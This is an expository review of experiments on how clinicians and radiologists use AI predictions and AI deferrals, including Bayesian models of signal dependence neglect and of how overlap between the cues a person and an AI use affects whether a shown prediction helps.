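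### Diagnosing breathless patients

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three quarters were doctors, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician judged nine cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), and a patient can have any combination of them or none.

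For each patient, the clinician read the history, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at the chest X-ray, and rated the likelihood of each of the three causes from 0 to 100. The clinician then chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD. The researchers compared these answers with the judgement of at least four physicians who had reviewed each patient's full record.

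The AI scored every condition for every patient, making 135 predictions, and was right on 75 per cent of them. The researchers picked out 28 predictions to hide, rather than training an abstention rule. The AI was right on 10 per cent of the hidden predictions and 91 per cent of the other 107. This design measures how clinicians react to a very good abstention rule, and most real rules would be worse.

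All the clinicians judged their first three cases without AI. For the remaining six, 125 of them saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the accurate predictions, but the words "the model defers to you" replaced the 28 bad ones. Before starting, these 134 had to pass a check that they understood that a deferral meant the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

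The results for the 28 conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong were:

| | No AI (%) | Wrong predictions shown (%) | AI defers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 63 | 53 | 62 |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| Condition present but missed | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| Correct treatment | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Treatment given but not needed | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| Treatment needed but not given | 31 | 41 | 42 |

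The abstract gives diagnostic accuracies two or three points higher, with the same pattern.

Showing clinicians wrong predictions clearly reduced their accuracy. Hiding those predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on treatment decisions. Clinicians who were told that the AI had deferred omitted 42 per cent of needed treatments, compared with 31 per cent when they worked alone, a statistically significant rise. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 per cent, which was not significant, but this is weak evidence that there was no effect. The study had roughly 240 readings of patients with the condition in each setting, and by a standard calculation it would need about 780 to detect a 7-point difference reliably.

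The AI's predictions helped where they were mostly right. Correct treatment rose from 76 per cent without AI to 81 per cent among clinicians who saw every prediction, and to 83 per cent among those for whom the AI sometimes deferred. Correct diagnosis rose from 80 to 86 per cent in both groups. So the clinicians kept using the AI's predictions after it had deferred on some cases.

### Why an abstention is evidence

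When an AI abstains, the person who sees this learns something about the case. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a condition is present should change by

log [ P(abstains | condition present) / P(abstains | condition absent) ]

where both probabilities also depend on what the person has already seen. The change is zero only if the AI abstains equally often on patients with and without the condition. Designers of abstention rules rarely aim for that, because they choose cases by how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

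In the clinicians' experiment, an abstention should have made the condition seem more likely, because on average it roughly doubled the odds that the condition was present. Across all 135 predictions, always giving the more common answer would be right 68 per cent of the time. That answer is almost certainly "absent", so about 32 per cent of the conditions were present, which gives odds of about 0.47. Among the 28 hidden predictions, the more common answer was right only 53.5 per cent of the time, so between 46 and 54 per cent of those conditions were present, which gives odds between 0.87 and 1.15.

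This happens because the developers set the AI's threshold, using other patients, so that it diagnosed each condition in as many patients as really had it. Each sick patient the AI misses is then balanced by a healthy patient it wrongly diagnoses, so about half of its errors concern sick patients, even when far fewer than half of patients have the condition. If a rule hides the errors, the condition is present in about half of the hidden cases.

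A clinician who knew all this would have raised her estimate when the AI deferred, though by less than the averages suggest if the same difficulties in the case had already moved her estimate towards the middle. But nobody told the clinicians how the AI chose what to hide, and their diagnoses moved the other way.

In the photograph experiment, a notice of deferral carried no information about the right answer, because half of the pictures shown with each message contained an animal. Participants could learn from it only that the picture was hard.

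### "Nothing found", or more effort?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three reasons why clinicians missed more. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the AI found nothing. They may think more readily of the conditions that do have a score on the screen. They may also see the case as harder and reason more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

The "nothing found" account predicts that clinicians will diagnose the hidden condition less often in everyone, sick or healthy. That is what happened with diagnoses: missed conditions rose by 7 points and false diagnoses fell by 7. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, gives the same picture. Its measure of discrimination is

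d′ = z(share of sick patients diagnosed) − z(share of healthy patients diagnosed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. It comes to 0.86 for clinicians without AI and 0.91 for clinicians told of a deferral, so they told sick from healthy about equally well and had become slower to say yes. When they saw the wrong predictions, it fell to 0.30.

The treatment decisions do not fit this account as well. After a deferral, clinicians withheld needed treatment more often, but they gave unneeded treatment about as often as before (41 per cent against 40), and d′ fell from 0.75 to 0.43. If they had read the deferral as "absent", they should also have given less unneeded treatment. The knowledge check counts somewhat against the account too, since every clinician in that group had just confirmed that a deferral did not mean "absent", though people can pass such a check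 and still be influenced by an empty space next to two confident scores.

Clinicians did not diagnose the displayed conditions too often, although the account based on what comes to mind predicts that they would. On the accurate predictions, clinicians who sometimes saw deferrals gave false diagnoses in 12 per cent of cases, the same as clinicians who saw every prediction. This is a weak test, because most of those predictions were for patients for whom the AI had hidden nothing. A more ordinary explanation of the same kind is that a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may feel that she has explained the breathlessness and look less hard for pneumonia.

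The clinicians showed little sign of extra effort. They rated cases slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17), but both ratings are close to "not at all difficult". The median clinician who saw deferrals took 20 minutes over the whole survey, compared with 19 for those who saw every prediction, and the knowledge check would account for some of that difference. Extra analytic thinking would also not obviously cause both more missed diagnoses and fewer false ones.

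Effort is a better explanation for the photographs. Bondi and colleagues believe that participants inferred that the deferred pictures were hard and so concentrated more. This fits the finding that the gain came on pictures the AI had got right, because looking more closely helps only when there is something in the picture to find. The researchers did not record how long people looked, so this explanation is still a guess.

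The order of the cases could affect every comparison with unaided clinicians. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have become more reluctant to diagnose as the survey went on, whatever the AI did. A group that judged all nine cases without AI would have shown whether this happened.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Participants answered one question about each photograph and saw one message, and "AI model deferred" could hardly suggest an answer. Clinicians answered three questions about each patient and usually saw scores for two of them, so the missing score looked like part of a pattern. The participants also probably had more room to increase their effort, since they were paid a flat £7 to look at 80 pictures, whereas clinicians are trained to read a whole case carefully anyway.

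Bondi and colleagues' measure of performance may also hide a shift in people's answers like the one in the clinicians' diagnoses. They report the share of correct answers on a set in which half the pictures had an animal. If a notice of deferral made people equally less likely to say "animal" on both kinds of picture, this share would not change. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy hardly changed (63 per cent to 62), and the shift appeared only when the researchers counted missed and false diagnoses separately.

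Other evidence suggests that telling people the AI has deferred may sometimes make no difference. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

In both experiments, on cases where the AI was weak, people did worse when they saw its prediction than when they didn't. Showing the AI's two most likely answers may be a useful compromise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 items that the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 that it got wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

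### Estimating accuracy on deferred cases

For the photographs, a rule fitted on people who worked without any message would underestimate them by about 3.5 points and so defer too little.

The error in using unaided clinicians' scores to predict how they do after a deferral depends on how much weight the hospital gives to missed illness. CoDoC's objective gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. When λ is 0.5, clinicians score 66.5 on diagnosis both without AI and when told of a deferral. When λ is 0.7, their score falls from 64.3 without AI to 61.5 after a deferral. If the AI scored 63 on the same cases, a rule fitted on unaided clinicians would send them to the clinician and get a lower score than the AI's. When λ is 0.3, clinicians told of a deferral score 2.8 points higher than they do without AI. For treatment, they score lower after a deferral even at equal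 weights, 58.5 against 64.5.

The standard loss in learning to defer counts only whether the expert was right, so it would not reflect the change in diagnoses. Mou and colleagues designed a rule for experts whose accuracy drifts, which updates after each deferred case on whether the expert was correct. It would gradually adjust to any change in accuracy caused by the notice, but not to a shift from false diagnoses to missed ones. Their simulated experts also become more or less accurate over time regardless of what they are told.

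New readings would fix this, as they would for CoDoC, if the clinicians see the exact message the hospital plans to use and the hospital counts missed and false diagnoses separately. The hospital would have to repeat the readings if it changed the wording, or if the rule started to defer a different mix of cases, because people who receive mostly hard cases may come to expect hard cases.

Deferrals can also change how people use the AI's advice on other cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. Everyone then got sound advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly (the top 30 per cent or so), 53.3 per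 cent switched to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2 per cent if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower if the AI had sometimes abstained (68.1 per cent, compared with 73.4), although that difference could be due to chance.

This happened even though the abstentions were random and so carried no information about the decisions. The self-rated experts did not become more confident in the AI's recommendations, so there is no sign that they took the abstentions as a mark of quality. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental burden, because people who think they know the subject tire of weighing advice against their own view. In their analysis, however, mental burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 points.

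The participants were not professionals, and the clinicians showed nothing similar, using the accurate predictions about equally well with and without deferrals. Still, if a developer measures switching rates with an AI that always gives advice, those rates may rise for some users and fall for others once the AI starts to abstain.

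## Chest X-rays: how far radiologists depart from Bayesian updating

Clinicians and photograph-sorters both did worse when they saw wrong predictions, but neither experiment shows what mistake they were making. They may have trusted the AI too much, or treated its prediction as new evidence when it repeated what they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues (paper last revised August 2026) designed their chest X-ray experiment to tell these mistakes apart.

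### Four screens and three designs

The 227 radiologists read X-rays in four formats: alone, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results), with the AI's predictions, and with both. Comparing the four gives separate estimates of what the history and the predictions contribute. The main analysis covers two broad conditions, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual in the heart or the space between the lungs).

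Ideally the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without the AI, but she may remember her first answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three experimental designs, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 on each kind of screen, none twice | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without the AI |
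| 2 | 33 | 60 patients, each on all four screens, in four sessions at least two weeks apart | She may remember earlier readings |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it | A second reading may differ just because it is the second |

Staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group, took part in the second design, and the other radiologists came from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The registration for the second design (Agarwal 2022, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*) lists estimating a decision model as one reason for the repeated readings. Memory does not seem to have distorted these readings, since radiologists moved their assessments towards a prediction on the current screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

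Before they started, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and answered comprehension questions. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust is unlikely to explain much of what they did.

### The diagnostic standard

Most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors mostly order it for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious, so medical records do not reliably show who had the condition. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to assess all 324 patients using the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if their five probabilities averaged above 50 per cent. By this standard, about 15 per cent of cases were positive for the two main conditions.

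Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel. The researchers measured it partly by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Statistically combining a radiologist's own probability with the AI's gave an AUC of 0.88, so each had some information the other lacked.

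The Mount Sinai panel was often unsure. For about 30 per cent of cases on the two main conditions, its average was too close to 50 per cent to rule out an even split, although five readers is a small number for such a test. The claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists also depends on trusting this panel. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants who had the clinical history, the AI beat only 43 per cent of radiologists, even though the two standards agreed on 89 per cent of cases. Participants may share habits that the panel does not, so their average opinion is not obviously a better guide to the truth.

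The estimated effect of showing the AI's predictions depends much less on the standard. Across all the alternative standards, the estimates ranged from a 0.6-point decrease in the radiologists' average error to a 1.9-point increase, on a scale of 0 to 100.

### What the predictions changed

When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their own probability and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent, but they did not become more accurate. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were off by 22.6 points on average, counting the right answer as 0 or 100. Seeing the AI's predictions raised this error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Seeing the clinical history lowered it by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. Readings also took about 4 per cent longer with the predictions. A $120 bonus for accuracy, offered to some radiologists at random,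 made no significant difference.

The average effect combines gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20 per cent but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Someone who knew how reliable the AI was and followed Bayes' rule could not, on average, become less accurate after seeing a prediction of any size, so the radiologists either did not know how reliable the AI was or did not follow Bayes' rule.

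Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the probability the radiologist gave without the AI. The predictions appeared to help when she had been unsure and to hurt when she had been confident that the condition was absent. This pattern is less reliable, because it would appear even if the AI did not influence her. If she first says 50 per cent, she is 50 points off whatever the truth is, so a second reading will probably look better. If she first says 5 per cent and the condition is absent, a second reading can hardly be better and will often be worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, since the prediction does not depend on her first reading.

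### Which radiologists gain

About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, so a hospital might want to show predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to identify these radiologists, using 140 radiologists from the first two designs and all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. The effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase, which is a wide range given that their unaided errors ran from 6.1 to 14.2 points.

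Years in practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain. When all three were used to divide the radiologists into two groups, the group expected to gain more gained 0.07 points and the other gained 0.09. A perfect predictor would have separated the groups by 0.83 points.

The apparent tendency of weaker radiologists to gain more from the AI is largely a statistical artefact. In a simple calculation, the gain was about 0.3 points larger for each extra point of unaided error. But the gain is the unaided error minus the error with the AI, so a radiologist who happens to read badly without the AI gets both a high unaided error and an apparent gain. To remove this effect, Yu and colleagues measured unaided error on one set of patients and the gain on another, and the association was no longer statistically significant.

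Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a somewhat stronger pattern among all 227 radiologists. He counted a reading as accurate if it fell on the same side of 50 per cent as the panel's average, and by this measure accuracy rose from 90.1 to 90.6 per cent with the AI. He also measured calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those with lower accuracy gained about 0.7 points more per standard deviation, and among equally accurate radiologists, better-calibrated ones gained about 0.5 points more.

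That is plausible, since someone who knows how often she is right should be better at judging when to listen to advice. But these differences are small compared with the variation in gains from one reading to the next, and the calibration result is not significant under two other measures. In a subsample meant to match the 140 radiologists, neither association is significant. Martin also discloses that he co-wrote the earlier study whose findings he was checking. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular radiologist benefits would still have to measure her performance with and without the AI.

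The size of the AI's error was a much better predictor of whether seeing its prediction helped. When the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it raised their error by 16.8 points, though this happened in only 371 readings. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high raised the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7. This is probably because radiologists tended to overestimate and low predictions brought their estimates down, although Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these results.

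### Estimating what the AI adds

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with the log-odds model, in which b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the radiologist's own information. The full model has one more ingredient, which is what she takes into account when she judges the AI's output. Call this K:

log-odds of her report with the AI = b · log [ P(AI output | present, K) / P(AI output | absent, K) ] + d · (log-odds of her report without the AI)

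If K is everything the radiologist knows about the patient, the first term measures only what the AI adds to that knowledge. If K is empty, she treats the AI's output as if she had not looked at the X-ray herself, which is called signal dependence neglect.

The researchers have her reports with and without the AI, but they have to estimate the term in square brackets, the AI's likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm is a difference between two log-odds:

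log-odds(present | AI output, K) − log-odds(present | K)

When K is empty, this is easy to estimate by comparing how common the condition is among patients with a given AI output and among all patients. When K is everything the radiologist knows, the second part is just her unaided report, but the first part is difficult to estimate because nobody can record what she noticed in the image.

Agarwal and colleagues use a radiologist's unaided reports as a stand-in for what she saw, because her probabilities for many conditions together describe it fairly well. A machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees then predicts the panel's verdict from her probabilities, the AI's predictions and her identity. This gives an estimate of how likely a condition is, given what this radiologist reported and what the AI predicted. The researchers split the patients into 20 groups and trained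 the model on 19 to predict the twentieth, so that it could not memorise the verdict on a patient.

This method works only if a radiologist's reports capture all the information that she and the AI both use. Suppose two radiologists each report a 30 per cent chance of an opacity, one because of a faint shadow that the AI also responds to and the other because the patient has a fever. The second radiologist learns more from the AI's output than the first. If their other answers are also the same, the method will treat them alike and overstate what the AI adds for the first. The first radiologist may then seem to underuse the AI when she is discounting it correctly.

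A radiologist may also notice different things on two readings of the same X-ray, so her unaided report is a noisy measure of what she knew when she saw the prediction. This noise would make the estimate of d too small. To correct for it, the researchers use the other radiologists' reports on the same patient as an instrument, a variable that reflects the X-ray but not her own errors.

### Three fitted models

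The researchers fitted three versions of the model to 11,420 pairs of readings from the second and third designs.

| What she allows for when she judges the AI's output | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing she has seen | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Her own view of the same condition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Her own view of every condition, and the AI's predictions for every condition | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

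If a model is right, its errors should be unrelated to the instruments, such as the other radiologists' assessments of the same X-ray. The J-statistic measures how strongly they are related, so lower is better. A significance test rejects the second and third models in favour of the first, with p-values below 0.001, but does not distinguish the second from the third.

On this evidence, radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen (signal dependence neglect). They also give it about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent, while giving their own information nearly full weight (automation neglect).

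The evidence for dependence neglect is the stronger of the two. The first model still fits best when the researchers use a different statistical method, or when they pool all the conditions for which the AI gave predictions. It also fits best when they first recalibrate the radiologists' unaided reports, so that a report of 30 per cent corresponds to a condition that is present 30 per cent of the time. But recalibration raises b to 0.60 and lowers d to 0.64, so the two weights are almost equal and the radiologists seem to underuse both sources by about the same amount.

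The researchers did not preregister the comparison, and they tested only one case, the second model, between a radiologist who ignores the overlap and one who fully allows for it. They also leave open whether radiologists update incorrectly or update correctly from a mistaken belief about the AI's reliability.

That second possibility deserves some weight, because the AI's predictions for the two main conditions averaged about 31 per cent, roughly twice the share of cases that the panel counted as positive. A radiologist who took the displayed number at face value would often raise her probability when she should not. This might explain some of the harm from predictions in the middle of the range, and it would fit the finding that predictions that are too high do more harm than those that are too low.

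### A radiologist at 30 per cent

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of an opacity, which is log-odds of −0.85. She then sees an AI output that is four times as common among patients with an opacity as among patients without one. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With the weights from the selected model, her new log-odds are

0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = −0.39

which is a probability of about 40 per cent. Whether this is too high or too low depends on how much of the AI's evidence is new to her.

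| What the AI's output adds to her own reading | Likelihood ratio given what she saw | Right answer (%) | Her report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is new | 4 | 63 | 40 |
| Some of it is new | 1.6 | 40 | 40 |
| None of it is new | 1 | 30 | 40 |

Her low weight on the AI partly offsets her counting the evidence twice, and in the middle row it offsets it exactly. But she moves to 40 per cent in all three situations because she does not distinguish between them.

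The difference can change what happens to the patient. From the radiologists' treatment recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the median radiologist considers a false positive half as bad as a false negative, which means she should recommend treatment or follow-up when the probability is above one third. She would therefore recommend nothing at 30 per cent and follow-up at 40 per cent. Changing her recommendation is right if the AI's evidence is new, but a mistake if it repeats what she saw.

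She can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a prominent shadow and puts the probability of an opacity at 60 per cent, and the AI's output is only mildly suspicious. Among all patients, such an output is twice as common when there is an opacity as when there is none. But among patients with a shadow like this one, it might be twice as common when there is none, because a real opacity would usually produce a higher output. She should then lower her estimate to 43 per cent, but the selected model predicts that she would raise it to 63.

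Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's evidence, taken alone, points in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. There, seeing the prediction raised the radiologists' error by 4.2 points, while a Bayesian's error would have fallen by 8.5. In another 25 per cent of readings, where the evidence points the right way and is no stronger than it should be, the radiologists' error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, it rose by 3.2 points. The selected model correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but it predicts smaller changes than those observed. The researchers sorted the readings partly by what the radiologist had said without the AI, so random variation between her two readings may have inflated the observed changes.

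When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, whereas a Bayesian would have given lower ones. The selected model also fits this pattern, but a model with automation neglect alone does not.

Radiologists lowered their probabilities, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that the condition was absent. This does not fit a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, in which radiologists worry about liability and report the higher of their own probability and the AI's.

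### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it cannot by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse. Suppose she allows correctly for what she has already seen, gives her own information full weight (d = 1), and gives the AI's evidence a weight between 0 and 1. Her log-odds then move in the same direction as a Bayesian's but less far, so if she crosses the threshold for treatment, the Bayesian does too. Whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is therefore the best one given everything she and the AI know, though it can still turn out wrong for an individual patient. Her only mistake is to keep some decisions she should have changed.

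The argument fails if the radiologist gives the AI too much weight, because she can then cross the threshold when a Bayesian would not. For example, she might start at 20 per cent and see AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 27 per cent, which is below the threshold of one third. If she gives that evidence a weight of 2, she reaches 36 per cent and recommends unnecessary follow-up.

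It also fails if d is not exactly 1. With d at 0.88, a radiologist who would have said 32 per cent says 34 per cent after seeing an uninformative prediction, which also takes her across a threshold of one third. At that threshold, though, this affects only radiologists whose own estimate is between about 31 and 33 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the theory to be a useful guide.

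Dependence neglect can do harm at any weight above zero. Suppose, as before, that an output with a likelihood ratio of 4 only repeats what the radiologist saw, and that d is 1 for simplicity. If b is 0.26, the output wrongly changes the decision of any radiologist whose own estimate is between 26 and 33 per cent. If b is 1, that range widens to between 11 and 33 per cent. Training that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more would make them err more often on such cases, although it would help where the AI's evidence is new. They would also have to learn to ask what the prediction adds to their own reading.

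### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated their assignment policy, which picks the option with the lowest expected harm plus time cost: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They measure harm, or decision loss, in false negatives and multiply it by m, the dollar cost of one false negative. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient, with or without the AI's prediction, and the AI costs nothing. The losses come directly from the experiment, so the policy does not depend on the log-odds model being right.

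For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a false negative costs less than $100. At $100, a $10 reading by a radiologist pays for itself only if it prevents errors equivalent to one false negative in every ten patients. Radiologists reading alone make errors equivalent to only about 12 false negatives per hundred patients, so there is little room for such a saving.

As m rises, radiologists take on more cases, up to 51 per cent of them. In most of these, the best choice is a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely best, because it makes them more accurate when the AI is confident that the condition is absent, and in those cases the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them worse. At the point with the lowest decision loss,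 the policy makes fewer costly errors than radiologists reading everything alone and saves $4.90 of their time per patient.

If the radiologists were Bayesian, the policy would never hide a prediction from them. The share of cases that go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction would rise sharply once a false negative cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision.

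In this experiment, the best system mostly chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist. The usual loss function for fitting a deferral rule compares just those two, so the result gives some support to the usual method of fitting the rule on unaided readings. As with CoDoC, though, the estimates hold only if the hospital hides the AI's prediction on deferred cases. Those are mostly cases where the AI is uncertain, and seeing the prediction reduces the radiologist's accuracy most in such cases.

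RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, reports that Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol similarly argue in an editorial for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists.

The policy considers one condition at a time, but a radiologist reads a whole X-ray. If the AI checks for opacity and she still has to look for a fracture, the hospital saves much less of her time. The evidence is also thin for predictions above 80 per cent, because few patients had them. The AI is an academic model from 2019. A more accurate one would probably take over more cases, and radiologists might respond to it differently.

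Agarwal and colleagues note that such a system may also change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive. In the experiment, radiologists read in the instructions that whether they saw a prediction had nothing to do with the patient. Under the policy, a missing prediction would mean that the AI was uncertain. The clinicians who diagnosed breathless patients changed their answers when they learned that an AI had deferred. The accuracy of unaided radiologists in a hospital that uses the policy may therefore differ from their accuracy in the experiment.

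Agarwal and colleagues also leave open how training or longer experience would change radiologists' responses to AI, and whether the results apply to other kinds of AI assistance, such as generative AI. There is some evidence that responses change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while their hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. They rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive flags at first and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned how good the AI was or stopped checking it as carefully, and the rate of agreement alone doesn't show which. Either way, a policy fitted to their responses in the first year would have been out of date by the second.

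## Shared information and unknown reliability: when a shown prediction helps or harms

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray. The cost of this mistake depends on how much of the AI's information the radiologist already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, derived when it outweighs the benefit of seeing the prediction. They start by splitting the effect of showing a prediction into two parts:

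reduction in the person's error = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The first part is how much the error would fall if the person combined everything by Bayes' rule. It is never negative, because a Bayesian can ignore a useless prediction. The penalty is the average distance between the person's estimate and the Bayesian's, and it is zero only if the two always agree. The split is exact for squared error and for log loss, the usual measure of error in predicted probabilities.

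An AI's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to how much its prediction helps an expert. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of sick people and 1 per cent of healthy ones, using different evidence. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5 per cent, but after both it is 83.1 per cent. If the doctor treats only patients whose probability of disease is above 50 per cent, she would treat after both flags but not after either one alone. But an accurate AI that repeats what she already sees in an X-ray adds almost nothing to what she knows.

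### A model of overlap

Amin and colleagues then model a person estimating a number, such as a radiologist estimating the width of a tumour. The image and the patient's records contain many small cues, each an equally noisy measurement of that number. The radiologist and the AI each average the cues they pick up. The overlap, written s here, is the share of the AI's cues that the radiologist also has.

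The model measures how good each source is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Write τ_H for the precision of the radiologist's cues, τ_A for the AI's, and τ_0 for what is known before anyone looks at the image, such as the typical width of these tumours. The average squared errors of the radiologist alone and the AI alone are

radiologist alone = 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A)

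A radiologist who wrongly assumes independence weights each of the three sources by its precision. The weights are τ_0/T, τ_H/T and τ_A/T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. A source with precision τ has an error variance of 1/τ, so it adds (τ/T)² · (1/τ) = τ/T² to the variance of her final error. The three sources together add T/T² = 1/T. That would be her whole error if the sources were independent, but shared cues push her own reading and the AI's in the same direction. The covariance between the two is s/τ_H, which adds 2 · (τ_H/T) · (τ_A/T) · (s/τ_H). The result is

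radiologist who assumes independence = 1/T + 2 · s · τ_A / T²

Suppose τ_0 is 1 and the radiologist has six cues worth 1/6 each, so τ_H is also 1. She already has two thirds of whatever cues the AI uses. If the AI uses three cues, τ_A is 0.5 and T is 2.5, so her error is 0.4 + 2 · (2/3) · 0.5 / 6.25 = 0.507.

| AI's cues (shared with her) | Radiologist alone | AI alone | Radiologist who assumes independence | Bayesian radiologist with the AI |
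|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 6 (4) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 (6) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

With three cues, the AI makes her slightly worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. Its new information adds 0.017, but she loses 0.024 by misusing it. With six cues, there is complementarity. With nine cues, the AI has her six cues and three more, and it should answer alone, which they call automation. She still improves when she sees its estimate, but she counts her six cues twice.

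In general, the AI helps a radiologist who assumes independence only if

τ_A > (2s − 1) · (τ_0 + τ_H)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. In the example, the AI needs more than four cues to help her, but does better alone once it has seven. The range that allows complementarity narrows as the overlap grows and disappears when s reaches 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which is three quarters here.

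### Why a better AI can be a worse adviser

Suppose the hospital in the example can buy one of two products. The first uses three cues, none of which the radiologist has. The second uses six, but she already has five of them. The second is more accurate on its own, with an error of 0.5 against 0.667 for the first. But the radiologist's error is 0.4 when she uses the first product and 0.519 when she uses the second, which is worse than reading alone. Even a Bayesian would do better with the first, with an error of 0.4 against 0.478. A hospital that chooses by the products' accuracy alone would therefore buy the one that leaves her with the larger error. Amin and colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to predict what people miss.

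They also argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays about the same as AI systems improve. If an AI picks up cues at random from a large fixed pool, the share of its cues that the expert already has will settle at the share of the whole pool that she has. They conclude that automation eventually performs best unless people learn to use the AI better.

But the AI might run out of cues to learn before it becomes good enough to help her. Suppose four of the radiologist's six cues come from the clinical history, which the AI never receives, and the image contains only three cues, two of which she has. Then the best possible AI is the one in the first row of the table, and she should read alone however much developers improve it. It is also doubtful that an AI learns cues at random. A new AI may learn the easiest cues first, and radiologists probably know those already, so the overlap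 between its cues and theirs could be high at first and fall later.

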